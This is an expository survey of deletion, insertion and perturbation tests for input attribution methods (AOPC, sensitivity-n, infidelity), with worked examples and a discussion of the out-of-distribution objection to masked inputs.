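# Deletion and perturbation tests of input attributions, and the objection that masked inputs are out of distribution

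## Input attributions, faithfulness and what it means to remove a feature

An input attribution is a list of scores showing how much each part of a model's input mattered to a particular output. These parts, called features, might be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a message or the columns of a patient's record. Deletion and perturbation tests check the scores by removing or changing the highest-scoring features, running the model again and seeing how the output changes. Much of the research on attributions relies on these tests, which need no human judges. Researchers disagree about whether the tests measure the right thing, mainly because a model trained only on whole inputs may respond strangely to inputs with pieces missing.

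An attribution method is the procedure that computes the scores. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines it as a method that takes a trained model f and an input x with d features and returns d numbers, each measuring how much one feature's value contributes to the prediction f(x). The paper points out that this definition has d unknowns and only one prediction to determine them, so infinitely many lists of scores would fit. Every method therefore adds its own conditions, and different methods often give different scores for the same prediction.

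### What an attribution looks like

An image classifier gives a picture a probability for each of a set of labels. Attribution scores for a classifier are usually shown as a heat map laid over the picture. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows one for a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used network, had also found a cow. The high scores for "cow" fall on the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

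With text, each word gets a score. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. The attribution for one post gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class.

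Input attributions are easiest to understand when the input is a table of features. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) explain why a small network predicts that a batch of concrete will be weak. Its low cement content and below-average age push the prediction towards weakness, while its large quantity of blast furnace slag pushes the other way. Attribution scores can therefore be positive or negative, as well as large or small.

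### The methods that recur

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to image classifiers, where it picks out the pixels that need the least change to affect the class score the most. But the gradient only describes how the model behaves very close to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a model with a single input x whose output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets a score of zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

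Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. On the flat curve, the product is still 2 × 0 = 0.

Integrated gradients is the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose. It starts from a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal (for photographs, usually an all-black image), and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

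IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Occlusion is cruder and easier to picture. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The score of a patch is the drop in output when the square covers it. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still in view, the top label became "tennis ball". Scoring features by removing each one alone is also called leave-one-out.

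RISE, from Petsiuk and colleagues, applies many random masks, each dimming many parts of the image at once. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks that left it visible. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, divides the input into pieces a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and switches off random subsets of them. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to samples close to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the scores.

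Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If the features are revealed one at a time, each changes the expected output by some amount, and a feature's SHAP score is its average change over every possible order. For features not yet revealed, the method averages the model's output over the values they might take.

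Occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP work by removing inputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) count 26 such methods in *Explaining by Removing*. Computing the gradient removes no inputs, and gradient times input estimates the effect of removing an input without actually removing it. Integrated gradients is a borderline case because it moves all the features towards the baseline together and never removes one while keeping the others.

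These methods can disagree even on a simple model. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two numbers, with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second 0, because the first is smaller all along the line between the baseline and the input. The Shapley value gives each ½. Leave-one-out gives each 1, since zeroing either number makes the output 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the first two answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right. All three methods describe the model correctly but measure slightly different things.

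### Faithfulness, and why human approval cannot establish it

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Confusing the two can do harm. They give the example of a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds sensible but has nothing to do with how the program made the prediction.

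Jacovi and Goldberg argue against having people judge whether an attribution is faithful. Anyone who could tell would already have to understand the model, and so would not need the attribution. Measuring whether people work better with the explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would trust the nicer-looking heat maps, but by design the scores reflect nothing about how the model makes its decisions.

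Another approach, which looks more objective, is to have people draw a box around the object in each picture and count how often the high scores fall inside it. Petsiuk and colleagues object that this can penalize correct attributions. If a classifier labels a photograph "car" partly because of the road, an attribution that correctly highlights the road scores worse because the road is outside the box. The newsgroup classifier is a similar example for text, where the attribution was useful because it looked absurd.

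There is also experimental evidence that visual inspection is a poor way to judge attributions. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heat maps from common attribution methods with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without access to any model. The two looked strikingly alike. They then replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output layer, and recomputed the attributions each time. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, gave practically the same map throughout. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed a good deal numerically, with many scores switching sign, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several blocks of the network had been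 randomized.

How much this counts against particular methods is less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the data and the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when the task is designed to control for this. That finding does not answer the point about the edge detector, which does not use the network and still produces something that looks like an explanation.

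Jacovi and Goldberg caution test designers that every attribution simplifies the model it describes, so a determined critic will always find some input where the attribution does not match the model's behavior. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, than to classify methods as faithful or unfaithful.

### What goes in the empty slot

If people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, they can experiment on the model instead. Every removal test rests on the idea that taking away a feature that mattered should change the output. Covert and colleagues trace this idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a way of looking for a cause by comparing cases that differ in only one respect. The test can also be run on the features with the lowest scores, whose removal should leave the output roughly unchanged.

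Even when the removal itself works as intended, a deletion test can miss what a model depends on. Suppose a review contains two words, either of which is enough for the model to call it positive. Removing either word alone doesn't change the prediction, although the model needs at least one of them. Tests that remove features in groups handle this better than tests that remove them one at a time.

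The larger difficulty is practical, because most models need a value in every input slot. The image network VGG-16, for example, takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and none of them can be left out. "Removing" a pixel therefore means replacing it with something else. The removal operator is the rule that determines the replacement. If the rule inserts a fixed value, that value is called the replacement value. Many papers call it the baseline, which is also the term integrated gradients uses for its reference input. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), for instance, defines a baseline as an uninformative input to which the model gives a score near zero.

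For pixels the main choices are:

- Zero. This is black in many systems, but in the network of Simonyan and colleagues, whose inputs had the average training image subtracted from them, zero meant that average image.
- Another constant, usually grey.
- The average of the neighbouring pixels, or the neighbours' values extended into the gap.
- A blur, which leaves large smooth shapes such as mountains visible.
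- Random noise.
- Generated content, in which a second model fills the gap with something that fits the surroundings.

In text, a word can be deleted without a replacement, since many language models accept inputs of varying length. The remaining words then close up, and the sentence may no longer be grammatical. If the classifier works from word counts, as in LIME's text experiments, removing a word means setting its count to zero. Some models have a mask token, a placeholder that can take a word's position. Sundararajan and colleagues instead replace a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, with zeros. They concede that no real word has an all-zero embedding, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an all-zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

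In a table, the replacement for a column can be zero, the column's average, or a value from another row. Zero is often a bad choice. In a table of concrete mixes, for example, it would describe a batch with no cement, not a batch whose cement content is unknown. Values from other rows avoid this problem, and methods such as SHAP average the model's output over many of them. The draws can ignore the remaining columns (interventional removal) or depend on their values (conditional removal). Training a separate model without the column removes the feature completely, but it takes more compute, and the test then examines a different model from the one whose prediction needed explaining.

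Covert and colleagues offer a strict standard for all of these methods. Once a feature is removed, its original value must not affect the output, so two inputs that agree on every remaining feature must give the same output. Blurring fails because the blurred patch still depends on the original. LIME's procedure for tabular data also fails because it draws replacements that differ from the original value and so depend on it. Covering the patch with a black square meets the standard. But the standard only ensures that the original information is gone, and doesn't restrict what the replacement adds.

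### In distribution and out of distribution

An input is in distribution for a model if it resembles the model's training data. Otherwise it is out of distribution (OOD), and training has not determined how the model responds to it. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines the term relative to the model under test, regardless of whether the input looks natural to a person. The same picture can therefore be in distribution for one network and OOD for another. For example, Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images with random parts zeroed out, so a photograph with a blank patch was in distribution for it but would be OOD for a network trained only on whole photographs.

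Zhu and colleagues use a classifier that separates black cats from white cats to illustrate the problem with replacement values. In a photograph of a black cat on a pale sofa, a faithful attribution gives the fur the highest scores, so the test sets those pixels to zero, which is black. Because the fur was already black, the output hardly changes, and the correct attribution scores poorly on the test. Blacking out the sofa adds more black to the picture and may even raise the score for "black cat".

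With a white cat, the test makes the opposite error. Zeroing the fur pixels turns the cat black, and the score for "white cat" drops sharply. The attribution passes, but part of the drop occurs because the test added evidence for "black cat". Masking with white squares would swap the two cases, and grey squares would cause the same problem if the classifier also had to recognise grey cats.

A black patch can count as evidence even when the altered picture is in distribution. If the patch is small, it can look like ordinary fur of a kind common in the training data. Blacking out half the photograph, however, also makes the picture unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone.

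## Deletion and insertion curves

An attribution scores every pixel in a photograph, so removing one patch tests only part of it. To test the full ranking, researchers remove features one after another, from highest score to lowest, run the model after each removal and plot its output. The output should fall early if the attribution ranks the features that matter most to the model first. The area under or over the curve gives a single number for comparing attribution methods.

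### Pixel flipping and region perturbation

The earliest version used handwritten digits. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, ranked the pixels of a digit by score, flipped them one at a time between ink and blank, and tracked the network's prediction for that digit. Flipping can test blank pixels as well as inked ones. For example, part of the evidence that a digit is a 1 is that it lacks the horizontal bar at the top of a 7. Flipping blank pixels where the bar would be draws some of it, whereas erasing them would change nothing.

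Colour pixels have no opposite state to flip to. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore generalised the procedure to any set of image regions and any way of destroying their content, and called it region perturbation. The attribution puts the regions in an order r₁, r₂, …, r_L, from most to least relevant. A function g removes the information at one region, and each step starts from the result of the last:

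x⁽⁰⁾ = x, x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, rₖ)

The score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages how far the output f has dropped below its starting value:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

The angle brackets denote an average over the images in the test set. A steep early fall gives a large AOPC, so a higher AOPC is better.

In the experiments by Samek and colleagues, g filled a square of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours. They chose random colours so that a region would count as relevant only if destroying it in arbitrary ways lowered the output. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared about the top of the ranking, not the order of the irrelevant regions. They ran each test ten times to reduce the effect of the randomness, on 5,040 images from each of three collections.

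Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had the highest AOPC on all three collections, ahead of the gradient and an older method called deconvolution. LRP passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. All five researchers had also worked on the paper that introduced LRP. They argue that the test does not favour their method, because destroying regions is unrelated to the rule LRP uses to divide the score.

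### The deletion and insertion scores

The version most people now use comes from the paper that introduced RISE. Petsiuk and colleagues carry the removal through to an empty image and also run a second test that builds the image up again. Their deletion score takes five steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution scores.
2. Record the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the whole image.
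3. Set the next N pixels in the ranking to zero and record the probability again.
4. Repeat until every pixel is zero.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve. Lower is better.

The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, N at a time, highest-ranked first. Here a larger area under the curve is better.

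The deletion and insertion scores use different removal operators. When pixels are inserted on a plain canvas, their outline can influence the classifier, which may classify an oval region on a constant background as a balloon. A blurred canvas reduces this problem because it has no sharp edges. But blurring works badly for deletion, because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. On ResNet50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME.

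### A worked example

Take a model with three features, A, B and C, whose output depends on which features remain:

| Features kept | A, B, C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A | B | C | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Suppose an attribution ranks the features A, B, C. Deleting them in that order gives outputs of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Each step removes a third of the input, so the area under the curve, with straight lines between the points, is

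⅓ × [(0.9 + 0.4)/2 + (0.4 + 0.2)/2 + (0.2 + 0.1)/2] ≈ 0.37

Another attribution ranks them C, A, B. Deleting them in that order gives outputs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and an area of about 0.53. The ranking A, B, C therefore has the better deletion score. It also has the better AOPC, at 0.5 compared with 0.375 for C, A, B. Both curves start at 0.9 and end at 0.1, because the whole input and the empty input are the same whatever the ranking, so only the points in between can distinguish the attributions.

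### Choices that change the score

The test uses only the order of the scores and ignores their size. Attributions of (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and (100, 2, 1) to the same three features get identical curves, so a good result is not evidence that the first feature matters fifty times as much as the second. The order also depends on how negative scores are treated. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which presents an attribution method for a recent family of image models, ranks pixels by the absolute size of their scores, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class comes early in the order, although removing it may raise the output.

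Step size affects both the running time and the results of the test. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and running the model after removing each one would be slow, so most tests remove pixels in batches or divide the image into square patches. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, removed patches at random and found that the prediction fell faster with small patches than with large ones, even when the total area removed was the same. The removal operator also affects the results, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that changing the replacement value can change how attribution methods rank.

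Researchers usually track the probability of the predicted class, but some track its logit, the raw class score that the network converts into a probability in its last step. Because the probabilities of all classes must add up to 1, removing a feature can lower the probability of "dog" by raising the logit for "wolf", even if the logit for "dog" doesn't change.

Other tests track the model's predicted labels. *TimeREISE* (2022), a study of attributions for time series, plots classification accuracy over a whole dataset. *Maximizing Invariant Data Perturbation with Stochastic Optimization* (2018) greys out the lowest-scoring pixels first and counts how many of 200 images change label, where fewer changes indicate a better attribution. Label counts are easy to interpret but discard information about how far the probability fell. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 can change the label, while a fall from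 0.99 to 0.55 may not.

### Most relevant first and least relevant first

The deletion test removes the most relevant features first (MoRF). A variant removes them in reverse order, least relevant first (LeRF). If the attribution is good, the output should then stay high for as long as possible, so a larger area under the curve is better.

With the ranking A, B, C, least-relevant-first deletion removes C, then B, then A. The outputs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the area is 0.6. Insertion with the same ranking starts from the empty input and restores A, then B, then C. The outputs are 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Both tests use the same four inputs, in opposite orders, so the area is again 0.6. In general, restoring the top k of d features produces the same input as removing the bottom d − k. Wang and Wang prove that the two tests are equivalent.

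The equivalence requires the same removal operator in both directions. It fails for the scores that Petsiuk and colleagues defined, because deletion sets features to zero and insertion starts from a blur. It also doesn't connect insertion to ordinary deletion, in which A is removed first. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) gives an identity for least-relevant-first deletion, in which the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area. Its formula for the deletion curve keeps the highest-ranked features until last and measures how much the output has changed. In the example, ordinary deletion gives 0.37 and insertion gives 0.6, which do not add up to 1.

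Researchers disagree about which order to trust. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion with the most relevant features first, because the early steps stay close to the original image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary black image whose effect on the score is hard to separate from the attribution's. Wang and Wang prefer deleting the least relevant features first. Removing a few features can make the prediction collapse just because the altered image is out of distribution, and most-relevant-first deletion gives a good score to any ranking that causes an early collapse, whatever the cause.

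Both objections seem sound, and they concern different faults. The two orders can also rank methods inconsistently, as *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found when the test used a fixed replacement value. A common compromise is to run both and report the difference between the areas, which in the example is 0.6 − 0.37 = 0.23. *MambaLIFT* does this on 1,000 images, using the mean colour as the replacement value, and then repeats the test with a blur.

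### Sharp maps and spread-out maps

Deletion and insertion also favour differently shaped heat maps. Covering a dog's eyes and nose may ruin the prediction "dog", so a map concentrated on the face does well at deletion. But showing only the eyes and nose on an empty canvas may not be enough to restore the prediction. A map that also gives high scores to the ears, fur and outline can do better at insertion because it brings back supporting detail sooner.

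*Making Sense of Dependence* demonstrates this with its own attribution method. The method divides the image into a grid, masks random cells and measures how strongly the output depends on each cell being visible. A coarse grid gives a more spread-out map than a fine one. The scores below are for the network MobileNetV2 on 1,000 photographs, averaged over 27 runs.

| Cells per side | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
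|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.402 | 0.097 |
| 9 | 0.354 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 0.340 | 0.090 |

Moving from 6 to 10 cells per side improves the deletion score by about 7% and worsens the insertion score by about 15%. The change in the deletion score is larger than the gap between the grid method (0.093) and integrated gradients (0.096) in the paper's main results for the same network.

The paper uses this trade-off to explain why RISE, whose maps are smooth and broad, had the best insertion score on all four networks tested. The grid method had the best deletion score on ResNet50 and VGG16, and gradient-based methods had the best on the other two. The pattern may not hold outside images. *TimeREISE* reports that, on time series, the spiky maps from gradient methods suit insertion better.

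### Judging a score

A deletion area of 0.37 means little by itself. The six possible rankings in the three-feature example have deletion areas of 0.37, 0.40, 0.47, 0.53, 0.57 and 0.60, so 0.37 is the best possible score there, but it could be mediocre for another model.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the range of possible scores depends on the model. It compares two linear models with four features, each set to 1. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the output in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. These contributions are perfect attributions for both models, yet the average drop in output over the four removals is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, which relies mostly on one feature.

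The highest attainable score also depends on how the model combines features. With all four features set to 1, a model in which either member of a pair is sufficient can score at most 0.6, because removing one doesn't change the output while the other remains. A model that needs both members of each pair can reach 0.925. Edin and colleagues tested real text classifiers on the same dataset and found that the highest attainable AOPC averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Such differences make comparisons of AOPC across models unreliable, but Edin and colleagues identified eleven papers at leading conferences that made them.

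Their correction rescales each score between the worst and best rankings for that model and input:

(AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

For texts of up to 12 words, they tried every order. For longer texts, they used beam search, which builds orders one word at a time and keeps only the most promising few. The rescaling can change which models appear to have the most faithful attributions. It cannot change the ranking of attribution methods for one model and one input, because it scales all their scores in the same way, but it can change their ranking when scores are averaged over many inputs.

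A random ranking is a reference that takes less computation, and it shows the result the test gives when the scores contain no information. In the three-feature example, random rankings average 0.49. Samek and colleagues included this reference and found that gradient maps did worse than random order on one image collection. The classifier had been trained on a different collection, and they suggest that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar scenes. However, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that scattered random masking can do well for reasons unrelated to the importance of the pixels.

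*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) compares video attributions with a random map and with a "Centre" map that ignores what the video contains. The centre map is a sensible addition because people usually film the thing that matters in the middle of the frame, so a method could do well just by highlighting the centre.

Scores for random rankings vary, and averaging over many rankings means running the whole test many times. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, propose using the attribution's own ranking in reverse, which requires only one extra run. Their Quality Gap Estimate is the score of the original ranking minus the score of the reversed one. For deletion curves, this is the already known gap between the two areas, apart from its sign, because reversing the ranking reverses the removal order. They add evidence that the gap works well as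 a reference. They also extend it to other kinds of test.

To check it, they scored every possible ranking of the columns in two small tables of data, 3,628,800 rankings for ten columns and 362,880 for nine. On the ten-column data, the estimate put two rankings in the same order as the original score did for 85% of pairs. Subtracting the average of several random rankings did as well only with more than six of them. On large photographs, the estimate had a clear advantage over subtracting a single random ranking when the test removed blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, but only a slight one when it removed single pixels.

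Reversing a ranking only changes the sign of the estimate, so the estimate averages zero over all possible rankings. A positive value therefore shows that a ranking scores better than its own reverse. Such a ranking is usually better than average too, but there may be exceptions, because the two measures disagreed on 15% of pairs.

### Rankings built to win the test

If the score depends only on the order of removal, it should be possible to search for the order that scores best. Wang and Wang did this with TRACE. An image divided into 49 patches has about 6 × 10⁶² possible orders, and they prove that finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They therefore use approximate searches. The greedy version repeatedly removes whichever remaining patch lowers the output most. A slower version, simulated annealing, swaps pairs of patches in the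 order over thousands of rounds. It sometimes accepts a worse order so that it doesn't get stuck on one that no single swap improves.

To see how close simulated annealing came to the optimum, they divided images into 16 patches and found the best set of patches to remove at every size. No single ranking can beat these sets, since each set in a ranking must contain the one before. The simulated annealing curves nearly matched this limit.

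On ResNet-18 with 49 patches, the best of eight existing attribution methods had a gap of 16.2 between the areas under its least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves, against 31.7 for TRACE. TRACE's gap was about twice as large under all three replacement rules tested. TRACE also found orders in which removing unimportant patches raised the model's confidence considerably. But each TRACE ranking is optimal only for the output it was built for. A ranking optimised for the logit reached a gap of only 25.0 when the test measured probability.

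Møller and colleagues' method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce the ranking, so that explaining a new image needs no search. Each training step keeps the top k pixels, for a randomly chosen k, and replaces the rest. The second network is rewarded if the original model still gives its original prediction a high probability. Averaged over all values of k, this reward is the area under the insertion curve, so training directly optimizes that area. They also vary the replacement among zeros, a blur and noise, to avoid fitting the ranking to only one of them.

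Møller and colleagues then scored Ra-NEM and eight other methods on 1,000 images by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. Ra-NEM scored highest on three of the four models. On ResNet50 it scored 0.607, and the runner-up, RISE, scored 0.568. On VGG16, however, Ra-NEM came fifth with 0.395, while RISE scored 0.532. They suspect this happens because Ra-NEM predicts the ranking for a new image without testing any removals on it, and sometimes predicts the wrong area.

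Even a perfect optimiser cannot always find one ranking that is best at every set size. Suppose "decent" is the one word that best preserves a positive prediction for a review, but "not" and "bad" together preserve it better than any pair containing "decent". No ranking can then be best for both one word and two. Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the best area under the curve is also best at every size if each optimal set contains the next smaller one. They concede that many real models break this condition, although their training method does not need it.

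The value of a win depends on the purpose of the test. A ranking optimised for deletion is directly useful to someone who wants to know which parts of a scan to cover to change a diagnosis, and Wang and Wang recommend TRACE for such uses. It is weaker evidence of what the model relied on in the untouched image, because a ranking fitted to the curve will score well whether or not the curve measures that reliance. RISE has a milder form of the same advantage, since it computes its scores by blacking out parts of the image and the deletion test also blacks out pixels.

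The heat map that scores best on a deletion test can still be noisy. When Wang and Wang divided a photograph of a crane into 16 patches, the best order for most-relevant-first deletion picked out meaningful parts of the picture, but with 196 smaller patches, the optimised map became noisy. They attribute this to small removals that disrupt the image without removing much of the bird, and they recommend testing with larger patches. They also point out that any metric has some explanation that maximises it, and ask whether that is "the desired explanation".

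## Tests that use random perturbations: infidelity and sensitivity-n

Deletion curves use only the order of the scores, but other tests also check their sizes. These tests change many random groups of features and compare the output change the scores predict for each group with the actual change.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, arrived at such a test after seeing two deletion curves cross. They had trained a small network on handwritten digits and compared two attributions for an image of a zero. Integrated gradients, unlike leave-one-out, gave high scores to the blank space in the middle of the zero. Deleting pixels one at a time in the leave-one-out order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, deleting them in the integrated gradients order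 had changed it more. Their explanation is that one blank pixel matters little while its neighbours are still blank, but removing many of them together lowers the score for "zero".

They therefore defined a property that covers groups of every size. An attribution method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

Σᵢ∈S φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to 0)

where φᵢ is the score of feature i. Leave-one-out satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction. If n is the total number of features, the property is completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies with a zero baseline.

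The three-feature model used earlier to illustrate deletion curves shows what the property demands. Removing A, B or C alone lowers its output by 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1. With those numbers as the scores, the predictions for larger groups are:

| Features removed | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Actual drop in output | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

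The scores satisfy sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-3 but not sensitivity-2. B and C are partly redundant, so removing both lowers the output by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone.

### Why no attribution passes at every n

The mismatch in that example is small, but for a model that outputs the larger of two numbers, f = max(a, b), there may be no scores that satisfy both sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2. Suppose a = b = 1 and removing an input sets it to 0. Removing either input alone leaves the output at max(0, 1) = 1, so sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0. Removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0, so sensitivity-2 requires the scores to add up to 1.

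Leave-one-out gives (0, 0) here, as it would for the review with two positive words. The Shapley value gives (½, ½), which divides the joint effect fairly but predicts a drop of ½ when either feature is removed alone, although the output does not change. The problem is the format, since a list with one number per feature cannot show that a and b are substitutes.

Ancona and colleagues prove a general version for five methods: leave-one-out, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, which is related to LRP and compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. These methods satisfy sensitivity-n for all n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. On a linear model, all five score each feature as its coefficient times its value. For a nonlinear model, the proof uses two features whose joint removal changes the output by a different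 amount than the sum of their separate effects, so either sensitivity-1 or sensitivity-2 must fail.

Interaction between features, not curvature alone, prevents scores from passing at every n. The model a² + b² is nonlinear, but at a = b = 2 removing either feature lowers the output by 4 and removing both lowers it by 8, so the leave-one-out scores pass at every n. (Gradient times input gives each feature 8 and fails.) For a given input, the interaction may appear only in larger groups of features. With max(a, b, c) and all three features at 1, removing any one or two leaves the output unchanged, so scores of zero pass at n = 1 and n = 2 and fail only at n = 3.

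### From equality to correlation

Because exact agreement cannot be achieved for most networks, Ancona and colleagues measure how close a method comes to it. For a given n, they draw 100 random sets of n features, compute the sum of the scores and the actual output change for each set, and take the Pearson correlation between the two. They average this over about a thousand inputs and repeat it for values of n from 1 up to about 80% of the features. They draw the sets uniformly from all the features. Zhu and colleagues describe the test as random masking of the highest-scoring features, which is a different procedure.

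In every experiment, the correlation for leave-one-out fell steadily as n grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend leave-one-out for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients or DeepLIFT for capturing how features act together. On a shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, all the methods agreed, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n. They infer that this network was nearly linear, with each word contributing independently of its context. A high correlation at every n is possible only if the features interact little, so the test can also show that a model has little feature interaction.

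Correlation is a weaker requirement than the original equation, because it stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by ten or if the same constant is added to each. Adding a constant has no effect because all the sets have the same size, so every sum shifts by the same amount. At any fixed n, the scores (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.1, −0.2) get the same correlation, although the second list marks B and C as evidence against the prediction. So correlations close to 1 do not by themselves establish that the methods can correctly report negative evidence, although Ancona and colleagues draw that conclusion from them. Their digit experiment is better support, since removing pixels with negative scores raised the output.

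Two other tests use nearly the same calculation. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) tested networks they had designed to produce their own feature scores. They removed features, measured how far the probability of the predicted class dropped, and correlated the drops with the scores. This compares features one by one, much like the correlation form of sensitivity-n at n = 1, and it also misses the importance of features that can substitute for each other. Leave-one-out scores also pass automatically if they use the same removal operator and output, because they then equal the drops.

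The faithfulness correlation of Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, uses random sets of features of one fixed size. It is the correlation between the sum of a set's scores and the change in output when the features in that set take baseline values. Ancona and colleagues use the same formula, but they replace features with zero and report a curve over many set sizes, while Bhatt and colleagues report a single size and leave the baseline open. The baseline could be, for example, the average of the training data or a value from a generative model. Using a single size gives a simpler result but doesn't show where the curves cross, which sensitivity-n was built to show. The linear datamodeling score applies the same idea to whole documents.

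Bhatt and colleagues warn that sampling only some possible sets may give an inaccurate estimate. The problem is severe for photographs. A 224-by-224-pixel image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and far more sets of a thousand, so 100 draws cover almost none of them. Scattered random sets also tend to contain a similar mix of important and unimportant pixels, which leaves little variation for measuring the correlation. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, therefore divide the image into segments of similar pixels, which are far fewer than the pixels themselves, and remove random sets of segments. They found that this gave a clearer signal on large images.

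### Infidelity

Sensitivity-n only considers features that are fully present or fully removed. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, allow any change to the input. A perturbation I is a list of amounts, one per feature, to subtract from x. The tester chooses a probability distribution over such lists, and the infidelity of an attribution φ is

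INFD(φ) = E[(Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here Iᵀφ is I₁φ₁ + I₂φ₂ + …, the output change that the scores predict, and E is the average over random draws of I. Lower infidelity is better. Infidelity uses squared error instead of correlation partly because squared error is easier to optimise.

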